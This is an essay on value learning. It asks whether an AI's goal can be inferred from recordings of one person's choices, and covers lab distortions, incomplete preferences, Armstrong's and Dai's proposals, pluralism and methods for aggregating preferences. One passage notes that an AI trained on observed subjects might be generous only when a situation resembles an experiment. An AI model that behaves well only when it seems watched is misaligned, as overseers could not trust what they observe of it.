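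Nobody can check the model against real crashes, but researchers can compare virtual reality with written descriptions. *How does the method change what we measure?* finds that traffic dilemmas give largely the same results either way. Results for other dilemmas can differ widely. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which people could save five lives by pushing a stranger off a bridge. About 10% of those who read the story said they would push, while up to 70% did so in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, concludes that the technology makes scenes feel more real and brings out more emotion. That could make behaviour more lifelike, but drivers in a headset still know that nobody will die.

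### Mice in cages

Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis argued in 1942 that a satisfactory experiment needs actual reactions to actual stimuli. Experiments on moral dilemmas rarely meet that standard because an experimenter can't put real lives at risk.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to a real dilemma by using mice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students first answered an online questionnaire about hypothetical dilemmas. A week or two later, in a laboratory, they saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They could let the five mice receive a shock or redirect it to the single mouse. The students didn't know that the machine delivered no shocks.

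In one study, students had to choose whether to shock one mouse to spare five others. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, but did predict something about how they thought and felt about the decision. People were also more willing to shock the one mouse when the choice seemed real than when it was hypothetical. In their reply to critics, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2019) still maintained that people react differently to real dilemmas. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that the mouse study wasn't the first such comparison and cited several from 2014 and 2015.

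A single yes-or-no choice is a noisy measure of a person's morals, so it would be surprising if a questionnaire predicted it well. Some of the hypothetical dilemmas may also have been too different from the choice about the mice, just as the dictator game was too different from volunteering. The result is still a problem for a recording made up of invented scenarios. If the subject says they would refuse to harm one to save five, but then harms one when the cages are in front of them, an AI that has seen only their answers will predict their behaviour wrongly.

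What a person does may not reveal their values better than what they answer on a form, since they may panic when facing a caged mouse but have time to think when filling in the form. But the designers can't find out which is the better guide by collecting more answers on forms.

### What goes wrong in the room

A subject's behaviour in a laboratory is genuine, but it is a response to everything they have observed, including the consent form and the camera. The recording accurately shows what they do in the presence of the form and the camera, and very little about what they would do without them. The causes of this difference matter because designers can fix only some of them.

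It is hard to extrapolate from choices with low stakes to choices with high ones. Take the subject who values 15 cents at 2 and the loss of 5 cents at −1, and assume that each extra cent is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. The curve that fits has a decline of about 4% per cent gained, and it never rises above 4.3 however large the prize. To risk 5 cents on a one-in-six chance of a prize, the subject would need the prize to have a utility of at least 5. An AI that trusted this curve would therefore conclude that the subject would refuse the bet even if the prize were a million dollars. Mosteller and Nogee avoided this error by measuring larger prizes directly, but only up to about five dollars. Designers can raise the stakes further if they have the money, and Wang and Navarro-Martinez's results suggest that they should make the subject earn the money. But they can't let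 the subject practise on decisions that affect the whole world, though an AI might use the curve for such decisions.

The effect of being watched is much harder to remove, since a complete recording requires watching the subject all the time. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's dictator games, 63% of players gave something to a stranger. *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013) found no such generosity when people made the choice in an everyday setting. Hiding the cameras would require deceiving the subject, and a subject who suspected it might behave even more strangely. Perhaps people forget about cameras after a few weeks. Recording people on their best behaviour may also have an advantage, because many would rather have an AI copy the person they try to be in public. But an AI trained on the recording might learn to be generous only when the situation looks like an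 experiment.

Missing options can make the subject appear to want something they would never choose freely. Sütfeld and colleagues gave their drivers no brakes, to force a decision, so the recording can't show that a real driver would try to stop. Researchers have also found that giving in the dictator game changes when players can take money from the other person. An observer who sees only the original game might mistake a reluctance to look like the meanest player for a wish to give. Designers can add brakes, or a button that ends the session, but they can't list every option an AI will have.

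Isolation and fatigue mainly affect the subject rather than the choices on offer. A tired subject probably makes more mistakes, as the hurried drivers did, and would then seem to care less about everything. Loneliness might change what they care about, at least for a while. Christiano's isolated subject needs to stay in the room only briefly, but collecting enough choices to infer a whole utility function may take months. Letting the subject go home at night would reduce the isolation and fatigue, but the recording would then miss the conversations, meals and arguments that influenced them there.

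### When the setting doesn't have to resemble life

Defenders of the identification approach can accept nearly all of this evidence, because the recording only has to pick out the subject, who is the same person even when bored, suspicious and playing for small sums. The subject can say later, in better conditions, what they value.

This reply works well for Christiano's 2012 definition, as long as the room, however unlike life, isn't too monotonous. If the subject only presses one of two keys, the simplest model that fits the recording may leave out whatever they never used there, such as their affection for their children. A very detailed recording reduces this risk, because a person's whole state of mind can affect their face, their voice and the timing of each keystroke.

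The reply works even better for Leake's proposal, which doesn't use Ana's behaviour to locate her. But both proposals still depend on what the person does in an unusual situation after the recording ends. Ana will know that she is in a hypothetical world, and the experiment with the mice is a reason to doubt that people choose in hypothetical cases as they do in real ones. Unlike a student with a questionnaire, she knows that a real AI will act on her answer and has a week to think about it, but nobody has tested whether those advantages are enough.

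If the evidence for utility inference comes only from a sealed room, any distortion in the subject's choices can become a distortion in the inferred goal. To prevent this, the AI would have to model the effects of cameras and small stakes along with the subject's other biases. Kosoy's PreDCA partly avoids the problem because it can use evidence from the rest of the subject's life. Sütfeld and colleagues' model has no equivalent way to avoid it, since they propose using the recorded choices as a guide to what cars should do.

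Imitation is safest when the recorded work and the later work are the same. Cohen's household does well by this standard, because the imitations do the same jobs as the people. When his system hands an unfamiliar decision back to a person, the decision has real consequences, so it is better evidence than anything the person did for practice.

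## Whether a person has a complete utility function to record

Evidence from ordinary life would avoid the distortions of the sealed room, but utility inference also assumes that the subject has a preference to find. If, for some pair of options, the subject neither prefers one nor likes them equally, their preferences fail von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition. The subject then has no single utility function for a recording to contain.

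### Two careers and a small raise

Someone who prefers neither of two options may not like them equally. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose the subject thinks hard and prefers neither, and the lawyer's pay then rises by £1,000 a year. The subject prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, so if they had liked law and music equally, they would now prefer law. But many people would still be undecided, which means they did not like the two careers equally.

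The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* collects the replies to it. Some philosophers think one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser doesn't know enough to tell. Others blame vague language. "Better career" may have borderline cases, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, however carefully anyone counts their hairs. Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

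These replies are about which career is better, but an AI that infers a utility function needs to find out which one the subject prefers. The subject can lack a preference even if one career is better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites empirical work by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences.

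Designers could test for a gap in the subject's preferences by making one option slightly better or worse, as in the holiday log. The subject pressed "no preference" once, but made a choice when the odds changed slightly, so this looks like real indifference. With the careers, the designers could raise the pay for law until the subject chose it, then do the same for music. If the subject is still undecided after a £20,000 raise on either side, the gap is at least £40,000 wide.

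The test needs a "no preference" key. If the terminal forces a choice, the subject may pick law about half the time regardless of the raise. A program that treats inconsistent choices as random mistakes could then conclude that the subject doesn't value an extra £20,000, even though they would always take the better paid of two jobs in law.

### A set of utility functions

Designers can represent a gap with a set of utility functions instead of one. The subject prefers A to B exactly when every function *u* in the set gives A the higher expected utility:

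A ≻ B if and only if E[*u*(A)] > E[*u*(B)] for every *u* in the set.

Here is an invented set of two functions, one that stresses security and one that stresses art:

| Career | Security function | Art function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 40 |
| Law, £1,000 more | 62 | 41 |
| Music | 40 | 60 |
| Music, £1,000 more | 41 | 62 |
| Call centre | 20 | 10 |

Both functions assign a higher utility to either career with the raise than without it, and both put the call centre last. They differ on whether law or music is better, with or without the raise, so the subject has no preference between the two.

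An AI with this set can turn down the call centre and accept raises. It can also settle some gambles. In a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare, adapted here to the two careers, one ticket gives the better-paid law job if a coin lands heads and the better-paid music job if it lands tails. The other gives the ordinary music job on heads and the ordinary law job on tails. The first ticket scores 51.5 on both functions and the second scores 50, so the AI takes the first. Hare thinks people should do the same. This is disputed because, however the coin lands, the subject won't prefer the job they got to the one the other ticket would have given them. Designers who use a set of functions side with Hare, perhaps without realizing it.

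The AI can't use the set to choose between law and music. A permissive rule would let it take any option that isn't worse than another. But that would allow a legal job with hundred-hour weeks that scored 90 for security and 5 for art, because nothing in the table beats it on both. The AI could also move the subject from the better-paid law job to music, and later from music to ordinary law. The subject prefers neither job in either swap, yet ends up £1,000 a year poorer. A programmer can prevent this by having the AI keep a record of the options it has given up and reject any option worse than one of those. Its choices will then depend on the order in which the offers arrive.

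A rule that always produces a choice has other problems. Suppose the AI picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is 41 for law with the raise and 40 for ordinary music, so £1,000 decides a career, although the subject said it didn't. The result also depends on each function's arbitrary scale. If a programmer doubles every number in the security column, the lowest scores become 41 for law with the raise and 60 for music, and the AI picks music.

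### What choices leave out

People can also want something and wish that they didn't. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. He also describes a test where children get the treats from whichever of two trays they don't point at. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point at the tray with five treats, so they get the tray with two. An AI might infer from a log of these choices that they want fewer treats. The children's choices are easy to treat as mistakes, but the addict is a harder case because both desires are real and a record of drug use shows only one. Asking the addict would reveal the other, but the AI would still need to know how much weight to give a sincere statement against years of behaviour.

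What people want also depends on the state they are in. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but rats short of salt want it even before they have tasted it in that condition. A utility function can still describe this if designers treat salt for a deprived animal and salt for a well-fed one as different outcomes. The problem arises when a person ranks the same outcomes differently in different states. Suppose the subject orders next Friday's dinner twice, asking for cake when hungry and salad just after lunch. Both orders are for the same dinner, and nothing in the log shows which should take priority.

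Experience changes values too. After ten years as a clarinettist, the subject may care much less about a lawyer's salary than they do now. Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* thought that even a person's considered life goals could depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they happened to hear. As Sotala points out, a utility function doesn't describe how values change, so an AI can't use it to work out how they might develop.

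Some preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but then asked for more money to sell the bet they had rejected. A terminal would record opposite rankings depending on whether people used it to choose between the bets or to set a selling price for each.

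New technology raises questions that nobody has considered. Sotala describes how American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A farmer recorded in 1890 might have insisted that he owned the sky over his fields without having any view about aircraft. To predict what view he would form, an AI would need to know why he wanted the sky, and a log of his choices might not include his reasons.

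### Working out one value from another

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI could fill many gaps by reasoning from values it already knows. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. In general, the value of an outcome *o* is

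V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes,

where r(*o*) is what the person would give *o* for its own sake. An impact is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of something else.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0. She believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%, so she expects −8 with it and −20 without it. If she gets nothing else from the vaccine, it is worth 12 to her. If she learns that a new strain has made it useless, its value falls to zero. An AI that stored only "vaccinated: 12" would lack the information needed to update that number.

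This convincingly fills gaps about means, and it covers disasters that have never happened, since they would destroy things people already value. It also handles the farmer's case if he only wanted to stop a neighbour from building over his barn. It helps less with the careers, where the subject may know exactly what each job offers and still have no exchange rate between security and art. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected value in a basic common currency, which suggests there may be such a rate. But the theory defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it. If that judgement depends on their mood or on what they experienced first, the definition doesn't give a single number.

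### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing can fail when, for example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may choose one without ever finding a way to compare the two.

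For an AI that helps one person, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the person's utility function with the ideal of a good assistant. They also favour models that make hard choices visible. An assistant with such a model could describe the choice and let the person decide. This is a sensible way to handle a gap in the person's preferences when the person is available and the decision can wait. It is less useful when an AI takes its goal from a finished recording and then acts for a long time without asking anyone.

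### Building the missing function

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine values, agrees that people don't have ready-made utility functions, but he wants to construct them. He discusses his plan, which has five main steps, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

1. Find the person's partial preferences. These are comparisons inside a small mental model, such as seeing a film with a friend or without one, that leave out the rest of the universe. Each gets a weight for its strength.
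2. Find more of them with short hypothetical questions. Long conversations are risky because they can create preferences that weren't there before.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to every situation. A fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.
4. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences. The addict's wish to be free of the craving would reduce the craving's weight.
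5. Add up the results. Preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so the method combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic reply, describes the method as working down from the highest level of preferences and updating the procedure after each level.

Armstrong gets around his own theorem by assuming that preferences are in people's mental models. To find those models, designers would have to rely on the subject to answer honestly or learn to read the brain.

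He considers it relatively easy to deal with values that are contradictory, changeable or open to manipulation. Contradictory wants, for example, rarely rule out every compromise. The hard problem is that values are underdefined. If an elected leader starts to behave like an autocrat, citizens may believe both in resisting tyranny and in tolerating bad governments until the next election, but have no preference about a case that combines the two because they have never considered it.

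Armstrong still wants a complete function, for two reasons. People without one can lose value for nothing, as in the career swaps, and their values may drift in directions that nobody chose. The first reason is fairly weak, since an AI that remembers what it has given up can avoid those losses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must maximise a single utility function. Drift is a more serious worry. If the subject fills each gap when it comes up, their final values may depend on the order of events, and anyone who controls that order has some control over the values.

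Completing the function means inventing preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* shows this with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot dislikes each step an egg takes along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The method needs values for both, so it sets the average value of the belt positions equal to the value of the floor. With four positions, a loss of 1 for each step and the floor at 0, the belt positions would be worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. This ranks an egg at the start of the belt above one on the floor, a preference the robot never had. In the toy model, the robot also has a preference that only the sorting bins should matter, which removes these odd values. A human subject might have no preference that fixes the problem.

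Applying the same default to the careers gives the two legal jobs the same average as the two musical jobs. Law with the raise then beats ordinary music, as it did under the lowest-score rule. This does the subject little harm, because they would accept either job. It would matter more if the AI were choosing between very different futures for a whole society. Armstrong hopes the details of the construction won't matter much as long as the result avoids disasters. He would also avoid futures where people's moral categories break down, because a large loss seems more likely there than a large gain.

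One reader of Armstrong's agenda valued positive conscious experience but didn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. The reader doubted that machine learning could extend this preference to every possible universe, and Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. Another reader observed that once the designers have chosen a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. Armstrong said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function instead of learning it. Two teams could therefore build different functions from the same recording without either being wrong about the person recorded.

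Armstrong could have asked the subject to reflect until all their preferences were consistent, but he thinks this would discard too much. People can easily make their preferences consistent by making them very simple, and many different people might end up with the same simple values.

### Learning how the subject wants to reflect

Wei Dai, who raised the problem of changing values in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, also suggested a two-stage way to handle it. The AI first learns only how the person wants their life to go while they work out their values. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to and some help from the AI, without strong pressure on their conclusions. The AI then predicts a range of lives that fit this description and learns the full utility function from those lives alone.

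In Christiano's version of simulated deliberation, the designers choose the environment, whereas here the subject chooses it. The first stage needs a much smaller recording, since it covers one topic that the subject can discuss directly.

The essay's author replied that the proposal treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go, and that they can be wrong about that too. For example, people may ask for freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go. He wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI make such arguments safely. The essay's author thought the result might still be close enough to produce a great future.

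The second stage may also produce more than one utility function. If the subject ends up devoted to art in half of the predicted lives and to security in the other half, the AI again has a set of functions that disagree. One commenter hoped that the values a person could end up with would cluster around what they already cared about most. If so, the disagreements would be small, but nobody has tested this.

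The author defended the idea of a true utility function by imagining a ranking of every course of action open to the AI. The designers could take the best course and find a function that it maximises. But if the ranking doesn't compare some courses with each other, there may be several with none ranked above them, each maximising a different function.

### What a longer recording could settle

A longer recording would help wherever the subject has a preference that the designers haven't seen. The designers could record the subject hungry, rested, frightened and bored, and learn how each state affects what the subject wants. They could ask for reasons as well as choices, which would have helped with the farmer. They could also measure how wide the career gap is, and find out whether the subject would close it after a month in each job.

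A recording over many years would show how the subject's values changed, but only along the path they happened to take. Even if the designers could simulate every other path, they would learn where each one led, but not which changes were improvements. Similarly, complete data about the addict would describe both desires but include no rule for weighing them. Choosing between the two orders for Friday's dinner, or between the two rankings of the bets, also requires a rule that isn't in the recording.

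The designers could ask the subject for these rules. Many people have views about which of their moods to trust, and those views are a much better basis than a programmer's default. But on some questions the subject will have no view, and asking will create one. Chang thinks this is how people properly settle a choice between options that are on a par. They commit to one, and the commitment gives them a new reason to stay with it. If she is right, a recording that ended the day before the subject chose the clarinet would not contain that reason, and the subject would not gain it if an AI chose for them.

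## Whether one person can stand for everyone else

An AI that takes its goal from a recording of one person will affect billions of people who were not recorded. The subject may be atypical, so a goal that suits them may suit few others. Designers can reduce this risk by recording more people. But even a typical subject may have no right to decide for everyone else, because being typical doesn't give a person authority over others.

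### How rare a typical person is

If 60% of people hold the majority view on each of ten independent yes-or-no questions about how the world should go, the chance that a random person holds all ten majority views is 0.6¹⁰, or about one in 165. The average person holds six of them, and about one person in six disagrees with the majority on at least six questions.

Real opinions are correlated. In the extreme case, anyone who holds one majority view holds all ten, so a random subject has a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority on everything and a 40% chance of disagreeing on everything. Both outcomes are much more likely than they would be if opinions were independent.

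The result also depends on how divided people are. If 90% of people hold the majority view on each of ten independent questions, about 35% hold the majority view on all ten. Choosing an atypical person to record might do little harm if nearly everyone agrees about the most important things, such as not wanting humanity to die out, and people split 60 to 40 only over less important ones.

### How much people differ

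Much of the recent evidence concerns what people want from chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then talked to 21 language models, mostly about values and controversial topics. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether value alignment itself was important, giving it an average rating of 54, with about two thirds of ratings between 28 and 80.

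No model suited most people. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the first choice only 45% of the time against three others, where chance would give 25%. People who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that the same 1,500 people wrote for an imaginary AI. Most values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Truthfulness was the exception at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. These percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the answers averaged only 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still doesn't want an AI to lie to them. But short answers don't explain why some people asked for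 a human-like model and others asked for the opposite.

Choosing a subject from the right country wouldn't help much, because values vary widely within each country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as a request for travel recommendations, and picked the best of four replies. Many of the sets contrasted traditional with secular values, or physical and economic security with self-expression. The researchers scored the choices and averaged the scores for each person. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

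Some of that spread is noise. If about seven of a person's 20 requests tested each contrast, someone who chose at random would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle. The researchers wrote the replies to bring out differences, so the study shows that people disagree when the options differ in values, but it is weaker evidence of how often they disagree in ordinary use.

A language model would not be a more neutral stand-in than a person. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were in the secular and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

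The best evidence that these differences matter less than they seem to comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the PRISM participants. *PRISM-X* trained one model on everyone's earlier ratings and another that adapted to each individual. Participants then talked to both without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.33 points above a generic model and the individual one 5.78 points above it. Three quarters of the individual model's improvement therefore came from preferences that the participants shared.

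This is an encouraging sign that one person's preferences will suit others, but the test was fairly easy. Both trained models gave longer answers, which people tended to like, so the participants' shared preferences may have been partly for length. Nobody tried a model adapted to a different participant, which would have been a more direct test. People who like the same chatbot can also disagree about what an AI should do with the world.

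The differences also seem fairly stable. When participants reread the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, but more of them would probably have rejected the instructions if these had only recorded a passing mood.

### Who would volunteer

PRISM recruited participants separately in 33 countries to get a diverse sample. The sample still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. The task took 70 minutes online and paid £9 an hour.

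Months in a sealed room would filter people much more severely. Most parents of young children couldn't go, and neither could people who care for relatives or can't leave their jobs. Anyone who hates surveillance would refuse, so the AI would probably learn about privacy from someone who cares unusually little about it.

The designers would then choose among the volunteers. Christiano's subject has to be clever and careful enough to handle enormous computing power, so the designers would want someone atypical. Leake's recording takes almost no time, but Ana has to be able to express a goal as a mathematical formula, which rules out nearly everybody.

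### Fairness without agreement

Suppose the designers find the one person in 165 who agrees with the majority on all ten questions. Letting her choose the laws would give the same results as ten referendums, at least at first. Most people would still object, because nobody asked them and she could change her mind the next day.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains why this objection applies even if the recorded person is very wise. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: people hold different but reasonable beliefs about value. Even someone who discovered the truth about morality would be unlikely to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone. An AI that followed this person's doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and if the technology is powerful, this could become a form of domination.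 Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements.

He also doubts that designers can avoid the problem by learning from behaviour. They still have to decide whose behaviour to use, and what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do. This applies to large datasets as well as to a single recording. His example of a large dataset is the Moral Machine experiment (2018), in which people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare.

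Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to start with what people already agree on, even if for different reasons, such as basic human rights. Designers who record a single subject could have the AI reject any goal that violates those rights. But rights against violence, which have the widest support, rule out some actions without providing a goal, and rights to goods such as health care have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. One survey of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant.

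Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst-off people most. A subject could try to reason this way, but would still know who they were.

The remaining way is to combine people's views, either by adding up their preferences or through discussion and voting. Gabriel points out that a vote can show people have actively endorsed a principle, which is more than showing it is justified. A lone subject might find a justified principle but can't endorse it for anyone else. The designers could plead urgency if a rival were about to launch something dangerous. That might excuse using one person's goal to prevent a catastrophe, but it is a poor reason to let that goal determine everything afterwards.

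### Extrapolating humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes taking an AI's initial goal from all of humanity. The AI would model the minds of everyone alive and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

The AI would act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. Agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about the status of some of these rules by the time he published them. The whole arrangement need not be permanent, since humanity's extrapolated wishes could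 lead to its replacement.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for not relying on a few wise people:

- **The designers have no neutral test of wisdom.** If they use their own criteria to pick the wise, they are taking over the world by proxy. If even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI has to extrapolate them anyway, and it might as well extrapolate everyone.
- **Including everyone is advice that enemies could give each other.** He imagines advising terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted to get it right. They would never agree to use only his values, and he would never agree to use only theirs, but each side could ask the other to include the whole world.
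- **A special role for some people gives everyone else a reason to fight over it.**
- **People develop through contact with others.** He doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, which is uncomfortably close to Christiano's later proposal.
- **A population may be easier to predict than a person.** Suppose 80% of people would eventually accept some claim. A prediction that the share will fall between 78% and 82% might be nearly certain, while a prediction that one random person will accept it is wrong one time in five.

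The argument about wisdom is persuasive against designers who pick someone they admire. It is weaker if they choose the subject by lottery, but a lottery could pick someone dreadful. The concern about isolation doesn't apply to Ana, who spends her week among colleagues.

Including everyone also carries a serious risk. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would be kind after extrapolation. The other 80% might exclude that minority, or allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent beings and torture them. In that case, a carefully chosen subject could do better than humanity as a whole. He accepts that the danger is real but refuses to write protections into the starting rules, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone.

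He would let the programmers stop. A person he calls the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human. He would limit them to about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). A subject who wrote a utility function with thousands of bits would have far more influence.

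### A subject who defers

A decent subject could turn down this power. Christiano's subject could tell the AI to ask people what they want, and Ana could write a formula with the same instruction. Even someone who disagrees with the majority on most of the ten questions can think that other people should get a say.

The recorded person would still have to decide who counts and how to settle disagreements. One decent person might choose majority rule for adults, while another might let every animal veto being eaten. Yudkowsky says of programmers who hand the choice to everyone that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

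Nobody could make the subject keep a promise to defer, either.

Deferring to other people works less well if the AI infers the subject's utility function, because their wishes then count only as much as the subject cares about them. If the subject gives a stranger a thousandth of the weight of their own child, so will the AI. The subject may also believe in equal treatment, but this would remove the favouritism only if the AI treated the belief as a correction to it rather than as another preference to weigh against it. An AI that imitated the subject instead would consult other people about as often as the subject did.

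### Recording more people

A moderate number of recordings would greatly reduce the risk of an untypical result. This table shows how often the majority view among randomly chosen subjects matches the 60% majority in the population:

| Subjects recorded | Match on one question | Match on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 11 | 75% | 6% |
| 101 | 98% | about 82% |

When the PRISM researchers simulated random groups of 10 to 100 participants choosing one language model for everybody, they similarly found that smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. In the American data, groups of 100 white participants chose models that served the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but served non-white participants worse.

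Counting votes on yes-or-no questions is easy compared with combining utility functions. Suppose the recordings give these utilities to Farah and Tom for three things their town could build:

| Option | Farah | Tom | Sum | Sum with Tom's numbers × 10 | Sum with Farah's numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0 | 10 | 10 | **100** | 10 |
| Park | 6 | 7 | **13** | 76 | 67 |
| Stadium | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **100** |

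Because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, the recordings fit all three versions equally well, but each version has a different winner. Asking people for scores doesn't solve this. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores on a scale like theirs are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

The designers could score each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. The park then wins with 1.3, against 1 for each of the others. But if the options also include an airport, which Farah rates at −90 and Tom at 5, Farah's scores for the original three all fall between 0.9 and 1, so her preferences among them hardly count. The library now wins with 1.9, against 1.66 for the park. Adding an airport that nobody would choose has changed the result, and a powerful AI could create far more extreme options. This method also gives the same range to someone who cares desperately and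 someone who hardly cares.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, but combining them can produce a circular result. With three voters, two may prefer the library to the park, two the park to the stadium, and two the stadium to the library. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can always meet a short list of mild conditions. Gabriel reports the economist Amartya Sen's view that a perfect system is unlikely and that making such rules is an art. People run elections despite this, so designers can still combine rankings, but they have to choose which condition to sacrifice, and they can't make that choice from the recordings alone.

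Another method is John Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement and picks the option with the largest product. If Farah and Tom would both get 0 without an agreement, the products are 0 for the library, 6 × 7 = 42 for the park and 0 for the stadium. Multiplying Tom's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the park still wins. But the designers have to decide what happens without an agreement. For a town, that might be an empty site. For the future of the world, it might be the world as it is now, or a war between rival AIs. People who would do well without an agreement could demand more.

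### What a committee wants

Christiano raised a related problem when he asked Kosoy what her method of utility inference would produce if applied to a committee, where the right answer seems to be a bargain among the members.

Kosoy replied that a committee can look very much like one agent. Suppose its members are rational and cooperative, and choose a policy that nobody could improve for one member without making another worse off. The committee then acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

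*c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where the weights *c* are never negative and add up to 1. The AI would recover something close to this sum from the committee's behaviour.

If Farah and Tom choose the park, for example, Farah's weight must be between 1/3 and 7/11. At a lower weight, the library would have a higher sum than the park, and at a higher weight, the stadium would. Further choices would narrow the range. The designers don't need to decide how to compare the two people's scales, because the committee did so when it compromised.

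The committee's weights also reflect how much power each member has. If Tom is shy and gives in every time, the AI will infer that his wishes hardly matter. Designers who wanted a fair result would have to make sure the committee was fair before recording it.

Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. To find the bargain its members would eventually make, the AI would have to work out how they would deliberate, which Christiano's own method does directly. Kosoy saw no difference in principle between an imperfect committee and an imperfect person, whose conflicting desires raise much the same problem. That is a fair reply, but it means that every difficulty of inferring one person's values also applies to a committee.

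Kosoy also noted that a weighted sum that matches a fair bargain among the committee's options may not match one among the many more options open to a superintelligent AI. Suppose Farah and Tom have equal weights, and the AI finds a plan worth 100 to Farah and 0 to Tom. The plan's weighted sum is 50, compared with 6.5 for the park, so the AI chooses the plan and Tom gets nothing. Under Nash's method, the AI would keep the park, because the plan would score 100 × 0, which is 0. Kosoy wasn't sure how serious this problem was.

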